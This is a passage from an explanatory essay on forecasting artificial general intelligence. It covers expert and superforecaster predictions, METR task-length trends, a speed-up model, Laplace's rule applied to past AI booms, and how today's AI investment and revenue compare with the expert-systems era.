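| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 50% by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 50% by 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A system that passes a long Turing test, exams and programming problems, and assembles the model car | Median of October 2032 |
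| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | The same as Metaculus | 25% by 2048 |

The Institute's forecast is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the conditional 50% chance of AGI by 2050 gives an unconditional chance of about 40%, and moves the median date to the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because different people may be at the median on each question. The experts also disagree a good deal, and Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Metaculus users tend to be unusually interested in AI, as 80,000 Hours notes, and the superforecasters of 2022 answered before ChatGPT came out.

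One of the panel's forecasts can be checked fairly soon. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 a model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. In late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. Reaching eight hours would require task length to double 4.15 times, which would take until spring 2027 if each doubling took four months, or spring 2028 at METR's older rate of seven months. The experts therefore seem to expect either that progress will slow markedly or that METR's trend will not hold for longer tasks.

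Forecasts from explicit models can also shift a lot with their inputs. The *AI 2027* group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a model that starts from $u_0$, the factor by which AI currently speeds up programming. Kokotajlo assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, so after $t$ months the speed-up is

$$u(t)=1+(u_0-1)\,2^{t/5}$$

He estimates that the speed-up is now 2, which would grow to 17 in 20 months. The evidence for that estimate ranges from a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, to a survey of Anthropic's staff, whose answers averaged 4. If the true figure is 1.04, reaching 17 would take 43 months, almost two years longer.

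Armstrong and Sotala argued that people are fairly good at predicting results that need only more work and money, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. This distinction applies to all these models. Extending METR's trend to AGI assumes that more of the same work is enough. If developers still need a new way for AI to learn on the job, for example, the trend can't show when they will find it.

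### What the failed booms imply

A sceptic can leave the details aside and argue that AI booms have always ended without general intelligence, so this one probably will too. Laplace's rule of succession turns this into a number. If something has happened $s$ times in $n$ trials, the chance that it happens next time is

$$P=\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of success, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely before the first trial. After three failed booms, it gives a $1/5$, or 20%, chance that the next one succeeds.

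The answer depends heavily on which cases one counts:

| Cases counted | Failures | Successes | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The booms of the 1960s, 1980s and 2010s | 3 | 0 | 20% |
| Only the 1960s boom, when leading researchers promised general intelligence | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's data | 15 | 0 | 6% |
| The three booms, plus chess, Go and translation, which machines mastered after earlier failures | 3 | 3 | 50% |

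None of these choices is clearly right. Muehlhauser's history supports counting fewer booms, because he found that the excitement of the 1980s was mostly not about general intelligence. The 15 failed predictions aren't independent, since many came from people who knew one another and had seen the same programs. Counting chess mixes narrow goals with a general one. The rule also leaves out differences between the booms, such as the enormous growth in computing power since the 1960s.

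So 20% is at best a starting point, because it doesn't take into account what present systems can do. If the evidence about them is eight times as likely when a boom leads to AGI as when it doesn't, Bayes' rule raises the chance from 20% to 67%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the chance rises to 33%.

Confident experts, eager investors and impressive demonstrations hardly change the odds, because earlier booms had all three and still failed. Broad ability in a single system is better evidence, because no earlier boom produced a program that could write a compiler, translate and learn unfamiliar games. But nobody knows how often a boom that stops short of AGI would produce such a system, so the factor of eight is only an illustration. A person who thinks that reliability or learning on the job needs a major new idea could reasonably choose a factor close to 1. The record of failed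 booms is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it can't show that the current evidence is weak.

### Money, use and breadth

Before 1973, AI depended mainly on government grants and had few users outside research. In the 1980s, companies invested their own money in it. A textbook Muehlhauser quotes says the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. It also says the chemical company DuPont used 100 expert systems, which saved it an estimated $10 million a year. Companies spent a billion dollars on AI in 1985, or roughly three billion in today's money.

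The present boom is far larger than the one in expert systems, which never had revenue on anything like today's scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's above $40 billion.

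AI is also in much wider use, though many companies have yet to profit from it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites census figures showing that 22% of American firms use AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) reports that 40% of firms with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

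The most important difference for general intelligence is that SHRDLU and XCON needed people to write new rules for each subject, while a company can use the same LLM for contracts and spreadsheets without anyone writing rules for either. That makes today's revenue less dependent on any single product, but it doesn't guarantee that the revenue will cover the spending. If data-centre equipment lasts five years on average, $725 billion of it has to earn back $145 billion a year, before electricity and staff. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $105 billion a year. The comparison is rough, because the equipment also serves other customers and not all the spending is on AI, but the companies evidently expect much more revenue than AI brings in now.

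Brooks doubts that the results of the next decade will pay back the investment, and calls the current hype the craziest he has seen in fifty years. He could be right about the investment even if models keep improving, because competition might push prices down or companies might build more data centres than customers need. After the dot-com crash of 2000, Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value, but its sales rose from $2.8 billion in 2000 to $3.9 billion in 2002. The Lisp machine makers of the 1980s failed for commercial reasons.

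Models could also reach a technical limit without a bust. If they stopped improving, companies could still earn a great deal by fitting the existing ones into their work, much as DEC kept using XCON even though the program never became able to do anything else.

However, a fall in investment and a stall in progress would each make the other more likely. Developers have improved models partly by using more computing power every year, so a fall in investment would probably slow progress even if the method had no limit. A technical limit would disappoint investors who are paying for abilities that models don't have yet. To tell which came first, researchers would have to check whether scores on new kinds of task stopped rising while laboratories were still adding computing power, or only after investment fell.
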